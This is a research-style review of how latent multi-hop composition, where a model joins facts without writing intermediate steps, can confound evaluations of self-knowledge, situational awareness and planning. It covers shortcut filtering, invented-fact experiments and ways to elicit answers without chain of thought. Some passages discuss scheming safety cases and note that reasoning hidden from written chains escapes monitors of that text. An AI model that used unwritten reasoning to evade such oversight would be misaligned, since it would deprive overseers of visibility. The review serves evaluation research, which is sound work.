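# Latent multi-hop composition as a confound in capability evaluations of language models

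## What latent composition is and how it can mislead an evaluation

In latent composition, a language model joins two or more facts without writing down the intermediate steps. A model that knows who sang "Superstition" and who that singer's mother was can sometimes name the mother without first naming the singer. This ability is ordinary and useful, but it can make capability evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, misleading. Some tests for more striking abilities, such as knowing oneself, knowing one's circumstances or planning, consist of questions that a model can answer by joining facts this way. A model that passes such a test may have the ability being tested or may only have joined facts, and the score alone doesn't show which.

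### Tokens, passes and hops

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models are transformers, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes as built from two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

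The loop lets a model store intermediate results in the text it writes. In a chain of thought (CoT), the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and each step becomes input to the later passes. Under a "no-CoT" rule, the model must answer immediately, so any intermediate result has to form inside the network, early enough for the remaining layers to use it.

Researchers call each step a hop. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) split the "Superstition" question into two hops, from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and from Wonder to his mother. They use the term "bridge entity" for a link like Wonder, whose name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

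*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer (Evans, 2026), gives an example in which a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. When the user demands an immediate answer, the model gives only a name, Camilo José Cela. When it is free to write before answering, it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. The bridge is 1989 in both cases, but it appears only in the second response.

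### Three ways to a right answer

The model can produce "Cela" in three ways. It may recall the answer because the whole question and its answer appeared in training, or it may combine two separately learned facts, either internally or in writing. Written composition is easy to recognise because the bridge appears in the text. Recall and latent composition both produce only the name, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the output.

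Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. A "regurgitating" model could output "Austin" without any knowledge of how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Anthropic examined, did represent Texas internally as an intermediate step. But in their technical account of the same example, Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step reasoning ran alongside shortcut reasoning.

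A model can also take a shortcut by associating two terms, without having memorised a sentence that links them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, consider a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has met "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same training text could answer from that association without working out the year, 1984. A model that simply guessed the United States would also be right. Evans concedes that it is often uncertain whether a model reasoned or remembered, and says only that the Swift answer is "probably not memorized". Apart from spurious successes of this sort, earlier models did poorly at latent composition, but Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT)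 reasoning* that recent models manage two or three hops with moderate accuracy.

Latent composition is one kind of out-of-context reasoning, which Evans defines as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text the model reads and writes. The reasoning may happen in the forward pass, as it presumably does with Cela, or partly during training. For instance, researchers trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions without ever mentioning risk, and the model afterwards described itself as "risk-loving". Arithmetic without written steps is also out-of-context reasoning. Latent composition covers only the cases in which the model joins separate hops as it answers.

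Safety researchers first studied the wider idea as a possible component of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, although the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed after standard fine-tuning. After training on many paraphrases of each description, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company, which adds a hop.

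Berglund and colleagues called this kind of reasoning a building block for situational awareness, and they were right to be cautious. A model that can do it might connect a safety test it is undergoing with a paper about that test in its training data. But the Pangolin chain is two lookups about a fictitious product, and a model can complete it without knowing anything about itself.

### When a score supports a claim

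A confound in an evaluation is something other than the ability of interest that could have produced the same score. A score supports the claim that a model has ability X only if a rival without X would score differently. Write S for the observed score and R for the rival, here a model that composes facts well but lacks X. The weight of the evidence for X against R is the ratio

P(S | X) / P(S | R).

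If the ratio is close to 1, even a high score is almost no evidence of X. For example, a score of 95% is no evidence of self-knowledge if a model that composes well but lacks self-knowledge would also get 95%. The denominator is the hard part because it requires estimating what a model would score by composition alone.

Failures also need to be weighed against rival explanations. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue misaligned goals covertly, partly because it failed a set of situational-awareness tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds those failures only moderately more likely if the model lacks the measured behaviours than if it just lacks agency or skill with tools. The paper also considers the broader claim that the model lacks the situational awareness that matters in deployment. It finds the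 failures only slightly more likely if that claim is true than under the rival explanations.

This is a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence about what the test claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduce language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. They warn that an unmeasured subtask can confound a result and advise running baselines on the subtasks alone. Most of their examples are of scores that are too low, such as when a model that can reason fails because it lacks background knowledge or gets the answer format wrong. Latent composition can also lower a score, if a model has the tested ability but cannot join the hops in time. The more worrying error is a score that is too high because composition lets a model pass a test of an ability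 it lacks.

Telling two confounded explanations apart requires a case on which they disagree. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added such cases to an earlier experiment, in which an experimenter sometimes altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. Since every trial was either altered or normal, "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards an unusual state. The four models they tested often reported tampering on these trials too, which suggests that the models were detecting unusual states in general. The researchers had to use openly available models, not the Claude models of the original experiment, so their result is stronger evidence against the design than against the original finding.

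### Three short items

For composition, a hop-matched control separates the explanations. This is a question that has the same number and kind of hops but doesn't require the ability the evaluation claims to test. Here are three evaluation items with a control for each. The planning item uses a small map with one-way links S→A, A→B, B→G, S→C, C→D and D→H.

| Claimed ability | Item | Hops | Hop-matched control |
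|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | What is the second letter of the word you would write after "Near the summits of Mount"? | prompt → Fuji → u | What is the second letter of the name of Japan's highest mountain? |
| Situational awareness | Who heads the company that trained you? | you → Anthropic → Dario Amodei (for a Claude model) | Who heads the company that trained GPT-4? |
| Planning | You are at S and want to reach G. What is your first step? | G → B → A | Ada manages Ben, Ben manages Gail, Cleo manages Dov, Dov manages Hal. Who manages Gail's manager? |

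The letter question comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a study that asked models about properties of the answers they would give, without allowing CoT. The researchers suspect that the model uses what they call self-simulation, in which it internally computes the word it would write, "Fuji", and then reads off the second letter. Computing the word is the first hop, which the model does for any prompt, and spelling it is the second.

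Whether this amounts to self-knowledge depends on the definition. Binder and colleagues require the model to report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, would not report. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models would derive it, although its hops have the same structure. The "u" of Fuji could pass if other models would have continued the sentence with Everest. A model that passes has privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks. Singh and colleagues accept that simulating one's own output gives privileged access, but they reserve introspection in the strong sense for a model whose internal states represent its other internal states. Composition is a rival explanation to this strong introspection, but it may be the mechanism behind privileged access.

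Only the first hop of the company question, from "you" to Anthropic, concerns the model's own circumstances, since who runs Anthropic is general knowledge. Even on the first hop, the model may only be repeating a stored sentence. Binder and colleagues make this point about the statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which was probably in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Berglund and colleagues require more for situational awareness. The model must know how developers build and test models like it, be able to recognise which stage it is in, and hold all this as knowledge about itself. They compare a model that lacks this self-knowledge to Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model that answers "Dario Amodei" may have a label for itself but no tendency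 to act on it. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since a model can know who trained it and fail at the second hop.

The planning item is a small version of the star graph, a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). Several paths lead out from one start, and the model must write the path that ends at a named goal. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the critical decision comes at the first node after the start. From there on, each node has only one link onward, so a model can follow the links without regard to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learn this "Clever Hans cheat" in training, which leaves them without the training signal they need to learn the first step.

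A model can find the first step by starting at G and looking up twice what leads there, just as it would find the manager of Gail's manager. The first step is therefore a less clean test of looking ahead than it appears. A correct answer shows planning if "planning" means only that the goal determines the first move, but it is very little evidence that the model compares alternatives or keeps track of a goal through a long task.

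### Where the worry comes from

People mistook simple processes for sophisticated abilities long before language models existed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof until someone discovered that its trainer was unknowingly cueing it with a breath. The paper also discusses attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which produced famous anecdotes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the researchers had been prompting the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs of begging for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the ape language researchers for never asking what more mundane process might produce the same behaviour,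 and they find similar gaps in research on AI scheming.

No single source sets out the general argument that latent composition is such a mundane process, so this section assembles it from caveats in separate studies. Researchers who study multi-hop reasoning worry about mistaking recall for composition, and those who study self-knowledge worry about mistaking other things for self-knowledge. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning a model to seek risk may also give it a stored belief that it is risk-seeking, which it would keep reporting even if the preference vanished. They say the point had been "floating around implicitly" in several papers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, likewise hold that a self-report must arise from the process it describes, not just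 match the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of positive findings on situational awareness, since a model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it.

These criticisms concern stored beliefs and familiar patterns. Binder and colleagues come closest to discussing composition when they suggest that self-prediction is itself multi-hop reasoning, but they propose this as a mechanism for introspection, not as an objection. Extending the criticisms to composition in general is a small inference. If a model can imitate self-knowledge by recalling a stored sentence, it can also do so by combining a stored sentence with a lookup, and a model that can join more hops without writing them out can pass more tests this way. Whether this happens on a particular test depends on whether the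 model can manage the hops involved. To find out, an evaluator needs questions that the model can't answer by recall or guessing alone.

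## Writing test questions that only composition can answer

A multi-hop question can show composition only if the model knows each single fact and has no easier way to reach the answer. The compositionality gap, an early measure from Ofir Press and colleagues, takes care of the first condition. In 2022 they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models often answered both single-hop questions correctly but failed the question that combined them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the measure to newer models. As a share of the questions whose single facts the model knows, the gap is

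gap = N(both hops right, combined answer wrong) / N(both hops right).

Suppose a model gets 100 two-hop questions, can state both facts for 80 of them, and answers 50 of those 80 correctly. The gap is 30/80, or 37.5%. The calculation excludes the other 20 questions because a wrong answer there may only show that the model lacks a fact.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40%. When the combined questions were reworded, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. The small models in this experiment typically erred by giving the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Larger models have smaller gaps, but Khandelwal and Pavlick still measured a gap of 39% for the largest Llama 3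 model, compared with 72% for the smallest.

Checking the single facts takes care, because a model that gets a fact right once may get it wrong under another wording, in which case its failure on the combined question is weak evidence about composition. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across several paraphrases. This stricter test removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed a single check. With only the single check, the failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

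The gap does not address the second condition, because it counts every correct combined answer as a success. One of the 20 chains above runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model can answer the combined question by association alone.

### Shortcuts and how to close them

Yang and colleagues checked how common this problem was in Compositional Celebrities, the dataset of Press and colleagues. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that contain both the celebrity's name and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, and for every question in three of the 17 categories, including the capital of the celebrity's country. Such a document doesn't prove that a model used the pairing, but it means that a right answer could come from recalling the pairing rather than composing the two facts.

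Their dataset, SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), is meant to exclude such questions. The table lists the main shortcuts, with the Scarlett Johansson question about the Summer Olympics as the example where it fits.

| Shortcut | How it produces a right answer | How SOCRATES guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pairing | "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" occur in the same texts | Drop the question if the two names share any of about 4.8 billion documents |
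| Second connection | The United States is also the country where Johansson was born | Require the host country to differ from the person's country of birth or citizenship |
| Frequent answer | The United States is a likely guess for any host country | Ask again without the person's name, and drop the question if the model is still right |
| Partial match | "University of Washington" contains a clue to its country | Drop the question if either of two other models can guess the country from the name |

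Much of the work in writing these questions is choosing the relations, which comes before any filtering. Yang and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked for pairs of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely mention together. They preferred relations with many possible bridge entities and avoided those with only a few possible answers, such as blood type, because a guess would too often be right. They left out facts with several right answers, such as a person's children. They also left out facts that change, such as who heads a company, so that the correct answers would be the same for models with different training dates.

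This produced about 100,000 candidate questions. The researchers then searched for memorised pairings, using every known alias of the two names, and removed the questions affected, which left about 32,000. Thinning out the most common type reduced the set to 7,232. At scoring time, they also discarded any case in which the model wrote the bridge before the answer, as in "1984, United States", or listed several candidates.

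The search for pairings is only an approximation, because the developers of most models don't publish their training data. Yang and colleagues searched six public collections instead. For questions with countries as bridges, they also used Google Search to look for pages containing both names and removed the questions with a match. The models' success rates fell by only about 3% in relative terms, so hidden pairings probably don't explain much of the models' success on these questions. The guessing check can wrongly discard a question that the model did answer by composition, if the answer happens to match the model's default guess.

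The researchers could run a better test on OLMo 7B because its developers released its training text in training order, along with hundreds of snapshots of the model during training. Yang and colleagues took questions whose head and answer never shared a training sequence, and found 110 for which the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both single facts. The numbers are small, but this is about as direct as evidence from natural facts can be.

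When Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters against shortcuts, the measured rate of composition was about three times as high. But even a filtered question can't show how the model reached its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found many right answers for which they could detect no trace of the bridge inside the model, for instance when it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have memorised some of these pairings, but it may also have learned a direct mapping from one kind of thing to another.

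### Countries and years

The composition rate is the share of multi-hop questions that a model answers correctly without CoT, counting only questions whose single facts it knows and correcting for guessing. Yang and colleagues call their version latent composability and correct for guessing by dropping guessable questions. Of the 41 models they tested, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, with overall rates of only 8.4% and 7.6%. With CoT, GPT-4o reached 92.8%.

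The overall figure averages across types of bridge entity with very different composition rates. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the rate was 82.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 84.5% for GPT-4o. When it was a year, as in a question about who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born, the rates were 6.7% and 5.7%. Newer models do better on two-hop questions, so these rates for 2024 models shouldn't serve as a baseline for current ones.

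Years dominate the total because of the filtering. A person's name often appears in the same document as the name of their country's national anthem, so the filter removed most questions of that kind. Of the 7,232 remaining questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. If GPT-4o's known facts had been split evenly between the two types, its score would have been about 45% with no change in the model. A single composition rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the mix of question types. A control for an evaluation needs to match the evaluation item in both the kind of bridge and the number of hops.

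Yang and colleagues aren't sure why countries are so much easier. They argue against hidden shortcuts, since the bridge was hard to guess from the name and the Google check made little difference. Their tentative explanation when they wrote the paper was that pretraining text more often combines facts about countries, which would give a model practice in using them together. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

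### Inventing the facts

A researcher who makes up the facts doesn't have to search for memorised pairings, because no pairing can exist before the model learns the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is where Russ's spouse was born.

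The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the combined question, answered once with CoT and once without. These examples were meant to teach the general skill of combining a spouse with a birthplace. For the other 243 triplets, the training data included only the single facts, and the combined questions served as the test. Each question and answer appeared in 30 paraphrases so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it.

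All four models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the held-out combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but without CoT their accuracy stayed at chance. Accuracy could have hidden partial learning, so for Llama and Qwen the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The loss on the correct cities was about the same as on cities shuffled at random among the questions, so neither model had begun to favour the right answer. The researchers also tried to change the network's internals so that it would combine the facts, but this failed too.

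Llama did combine invented facts in easier conditions. In one experiment, both facts of a triplet always appeared in the same training document. In another, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put the two facts in the prompt, shuffled among the facts of ten other triplets. Accuracy without CoT was above zero in both experiments.

The result from the prompt is the more convincing of the two. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a document that contains Russ, Hay and Showing makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so the model may learn that pairing and skip Hay. If the document names only one city, the model can answer by associating names that occur together. The researchers made this shortcut harder by placing facts about other triplets between the two relevant facts. With ten other triplets in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained better than chance. A fairer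 baseline would have been a random choice among the cities in the document.

The last experiment mixed invented and natural facts. The researchers taught Llama new facts about fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created her favourite language. They built 17 small datasets this way, each with about 20 new facts. The model recalled over 99% of the new first facts and about 65% of the natural second facts. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without CoT, well above chance. Since a model can't answer correctly without knowing the second fact, its accuracy on questions where it knew both facts was probably closer to 30%.

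Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, arguing that no shortcut could have produced it. That is right for the programming languages, since nothing in an invented name points to Scala. But part of an invented name can still hint at an answer. In another of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could get from that name to a fact about Finland without having learned anything in fine-tuning. Test writers should check invented names the same way Yang and colleagues checked real ones.

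The researchers draw a warning from each half of their results. They warn of spurious successes, in which a model seems to compose natural facts but has memorised the answer or seen the facts together, and of spurious failures, in which the experiment itself makes composition harder than it is in ordinary use. The first experiment alone could have led them to conclude that language models can't compose without writing, and that people who monitor written reasoning would therefore see every multi-step thought. The mixed questions show that this conclusion would have been wrong.

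### Why newly taught facts fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the failure comes from how models represent the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To answer the combined question, it must use Hay as the input to a second lookup, and the internal form it learned for the output may not work there. They admitted that this doesn't explain why models can combine invented facts with natural ones. Studies from 2026 offer a more specific explanation.

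In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the training text by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, the text also contained composed statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half appeared only in single-fact biographies, and their friends and enemies all came from that same half, so no composed statement involved them.

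The researchers then fine-tuned the models on combined questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tried nine formats for the additional training text. With the best one, the model correctly answered 76% of the combined questions about the remaining exposed people and 1% of those about the held-out half, although it got 82% of the single-fact questions about the held-out half right. No format raised accuracy on the combined questions about the held-out half above 2%. Composed statements that named the bridge ("friend Delia Crane") didn't help even with the exposed people unless the training text also included statements that left it out.

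The 76% probably overstates how often the model composed its answers. The training text contained composed statements about these same people, so the model could have recalled some answers without combining facts. When Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which the model got both single facts right, its success rate was 60%. If all the right answers had come from joining the two facts, that rate should have been above 76%. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general way to compose.

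They conclude that a model must meet an entity in composed text during pretraining before it can compose facts about it. Other experiments suggest that this requirement applies mainly to the second fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on symbolic facts and sorted the test questions by which of their facts had occurred in composed examples. After long training, the model could use a fact it had only seen alone if that fact came first in the question, but it never learned to do so if the fact came second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) kept certain facts out of the second position but allowed them in the first. The model failed on the questions that needed those facts second, and its performance on the others didn't change.

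Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the different layers learn. When a model learns the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers look up the city and the upper layers only need to pass the result to the output. In the combined question, the lower layers first have to get from Russ to Hay, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers, and they did not learn to make it from the single fact.

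However, a fact doesn't have to appear in a composed example for a model to combine it with others. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed a small model every individual fact in an additional format, which used a placeholder to move the fact into the position of a second hop. Accuracy on combinations of held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if the model also saw composed examples of other facts, and only if those other facts appeared in the new format too. So the condition Karmim and colleagues call necessary is too strong as stated. The model needs to have learned the second fact in a form that the second lookup can use, and composed text is one way to provide it.

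This account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. In their fully invented triplets, the second fact was new and the models had only seen it alone. In the mixed questions, the first fact was new and the second came from pretraining, where it had probably appeared in many combinations. The link is still an inference, because the experiments behind the account used small models and artificial data. Nobody knows how much of the missing practice comes from natural text, in which related facts often appear close together. For test writers, the practical lesson is to put the invented fact first.

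### Natural or invented facts

The strongest reason to use natural facts is that most evaluation items depend on them. A model asked who heads the company that trained it draws on knowledge from training, and a control should draw on knowledge acquired in the same way. Natural facts also need no fine-tuning, which the developer of a closed model may not allow and which could change the ability under test. However, the evaluator has to filter out shortcuts without seeing the training data, and the filters may leave an unbalanced set of questions, as they did with SOCRATES. A published set can also end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer its questions from memorised pairings.

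Invented facts make a right answer much easier to interpret. But if both facts are new and the model learned them in separate documents, a wrong answer is almost no evidence about whether it can compose, because even models that can compose fail under those conditions. Pairing a new first fact with a natural second fact avoids most of this problem. This is the best way to show that a model can compose from memory at all, although the model may answer correctly much less often than it does with facts it learned in pretraining.

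Another option is to state invented facts in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning and leaves no answer to memorise. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) used the same chains of Wikidata facts to test composition from memory and from the prompt. For the first test, the researchers asked about the real entities and kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. For the second, they gave each entity an invented name and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so that the model had to follow the right chain from its start. Three large open models composed every two-hop chain from the prompt but only 37% to 64% from memory. Some of the successes from memory may still be shortcuts. The researchers removed chains whose non-adjacent entities are directly linked in Wikidata, but two names can appear together in many documents without such a link.

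Some models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a two-hop question about birth years, stated in seven short sentences, that models with 8 billion parameters could not answer reliably. The question involves three people, which fixes the guessing rate at 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, and adding unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Fixing the guessing rate in advance is simpler than estimating it afterwards, but it is only possible when the question writer controls the set of answers.

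Which error matters more depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can compose has to avoid spurious successes, and invented facts are best for that. Spurious failures matter more when the evaluator is judging whether composition could explain a high score on a test of self-knowledge or planning. A control that understates the model's ability to compose would make the high score look like evidence of self-knowledge or planning. The facts in such a control should therefore come from the same source as the facts in the item. The question about the company needs a control that uses natural facts about companies and the people who run them. The planning item states its links in the prompt, so its control can do the same with invented names.

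## Measuring composition when the model may not write out its reasoning

To measure a composition rate, a tester has to stop the model from reasoning in writing, but many current models reason before they answer unless the tester turns this off, and a few offer no way to turn it off. A model will look better at latent composition than it is if it reasons where the tester can't see it, and worse if the unusual format confuses it.

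### Getting an immediate answer

Testers usually start by telling the model not to write out its reasoning. For questions about real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues told models to answer "with a single noun phrase, without any reasoning". They also told models that there is always an answer and to guess if the question is ambiguous. Otherwise, a cautious model might decline to answer, and the tester would count this as a failure to compose.

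In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on mathematics problems and took two more steps to keep them from writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt put ten example problems before each test problem, each followed directly by its answer. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the start of the response with "Answer:", so the model had to continue from there. For models that don't accept prefilled text, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is weaker because the model can still write something else first.

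A model asked "Which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the year 1900 plus the number of squares on a chessboard?" should respond "Tokyo". The response "1964, Tokyo" doesn't count because it states the bridge, 1964. Like Yang and colleagues, Balesni and colleagues rejected such responses in their fine-tuning experiments. With open models, they also allowed only tokens that belong to a valid answer. This prevents written reasoning but makes the question multiple-choice, so the tester has to work out how often a random choice would be right.

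Worked examples can make a large difference. In a later study of multi-hop questions, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the sum of two facts. The model answered 64.7% correctly with no worked examples, 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times, still without examples, and 85.7% with both the repeats and ten examples. Testing with only the bare question would have underestimated the model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeating the question can make up for missing examples.

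### Reasoning that the tester can't see

Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, out of their tests of real-world facts because testers can't always suppress the models' chain of thought. This is the safest policy, but it would now exclude many of the strongest models.

With an open model, the tester can see every token. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, an open model that normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before the answer. They inserted an empty block so that the model continued as if it had already finished reasoning.

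With a closed model, the tester depends on what the company's interface reports. The interface usually gives a count of reasoning tokens, and a valid no-CoT response should have a count of zero. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a 2026 test of an OpenAI model, used the low setting for reasoning effort and a system prompt that asked for recall. All of the roughly 71,000 responses had a count of zero.

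Google's Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The prompt contained 20 worked examples and a prefilled response, and Greenblatt counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But OpenRouter might sometimes have failed to return reasoning that took place. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%.

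Greenblatt had some evidence against hidden reasoning. Responses could be at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit didn't change the scores much. The model also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which it should have handled well if it had been using hidden reasoning. Other testers can run a similar check by including questions that the model answers easily with CoT but almost never without it. If the model suddenly does well on these without CoT, it is probably using hidden reasoning.

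A test can also underestimate what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In Greenblatt's mathematics study, Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2% of a set of arithmetic problems right. Repeating each problem ten times raised this to 68.3%, but adding a string of numbers after the problem lowered it to 31.8%. The extra numbers probably did not make the model so much worse at arithmetic. Greenblatt later noted that Gemini models return reasoning much more often under some prompts, and such responses count as wrong. Testers should therefore report invalid responses separately from wrong answers.

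They can also ask again until they get a valid response. On one difficult question, Gemini 3 Pro always reasoned at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token. Greenblatt raised the temperature to 0.3, resampled until the model answered without reasoning, and got eight correct answers out of eight. Dropping the questions with invalid responses would be riskier, because if a model reasons mostly on hard questions, the remaining ones will be easier than the full set.

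### How many questions and how many attempts

At temperatures above 0, a model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt may be lucky or unlucky. Repeated attempts show how reliably the model answers that question, but not how well it composes in general. For example, one question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number is the sum of two numerical facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in about 80% of attempts, but got only 36.0% right on a set of similar questions. The single question was probably easier than most, partly because one of its two numbers was small.

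A tester therefore needs many different questions to estimate a composition rate. For each model, Balesni and colleagues drew 1,500 questions at random from a collection of more than 71,000 and asked them at temperature 0.

Comparing two prompts takes fewer questions if both are tested on the same ones. Models tend to get the same questions right under both prompts, so a paired test, which measures the change on each question, can detect a small difference that comparing two separate averages would miss.

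### Chains of integers

Greenblatt's multi-hop study, published around the start of 2026, gives the most useful rates for models of that period. Every chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as a person's age at death or the atomic number of an element. That number then selects an item from a numbered series, such as the US states in the order they joined the Union or the winners of an award by year. A third hop can ask for a fact about that item, such as a state's motto or the day of the month a prize winner was born. If that fact is also a number, it can start another hop.

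Linking the hops through integers makes it less likely that the model has memorised the pairing, since few texts would connect chess with Tokyo through the number 64. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that work almost like names. For example, "the first person on the Moon" is so closely tied to Neil Armstrong that asking where that person was born is nearly a one-hop question.

To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose series with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The Olympics question above would fail this requirement, because London hosted two of the 22 Summer Games from 1900 to 1996. If every Games were equally likely to come up, a model that always answered "London" would be right 9% of the time. Greenblatt applied the same limit to the intermediate values, since a model that guesses the bridge correctly has only one hop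 left.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason. Wrong answers without CoT were therefore mostly failures to compose, at least for the stronger models. The best no-CoT results were as follows:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. On three hops, GPT-4's score is also no better than guessing could produce, and Opus 4's is only slightly better. If guessing succeeds 5% of the time, the standard correction is (score − 0.05) / 0.95, which lowers Opus 4's score from 7% to about 2% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 34% to about 31%. Newer models don't always score higher, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

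The choice of facts affects the rate too. Greenblatt made an easier two-hop set that used only states and elements in the second hop and left out some obscure facts about state legislatures. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's score fell because the easier set had no questions about award winners, which the model may recall unusually well. A tester therefore can't assume that a set of famous facts will be easier for every model.

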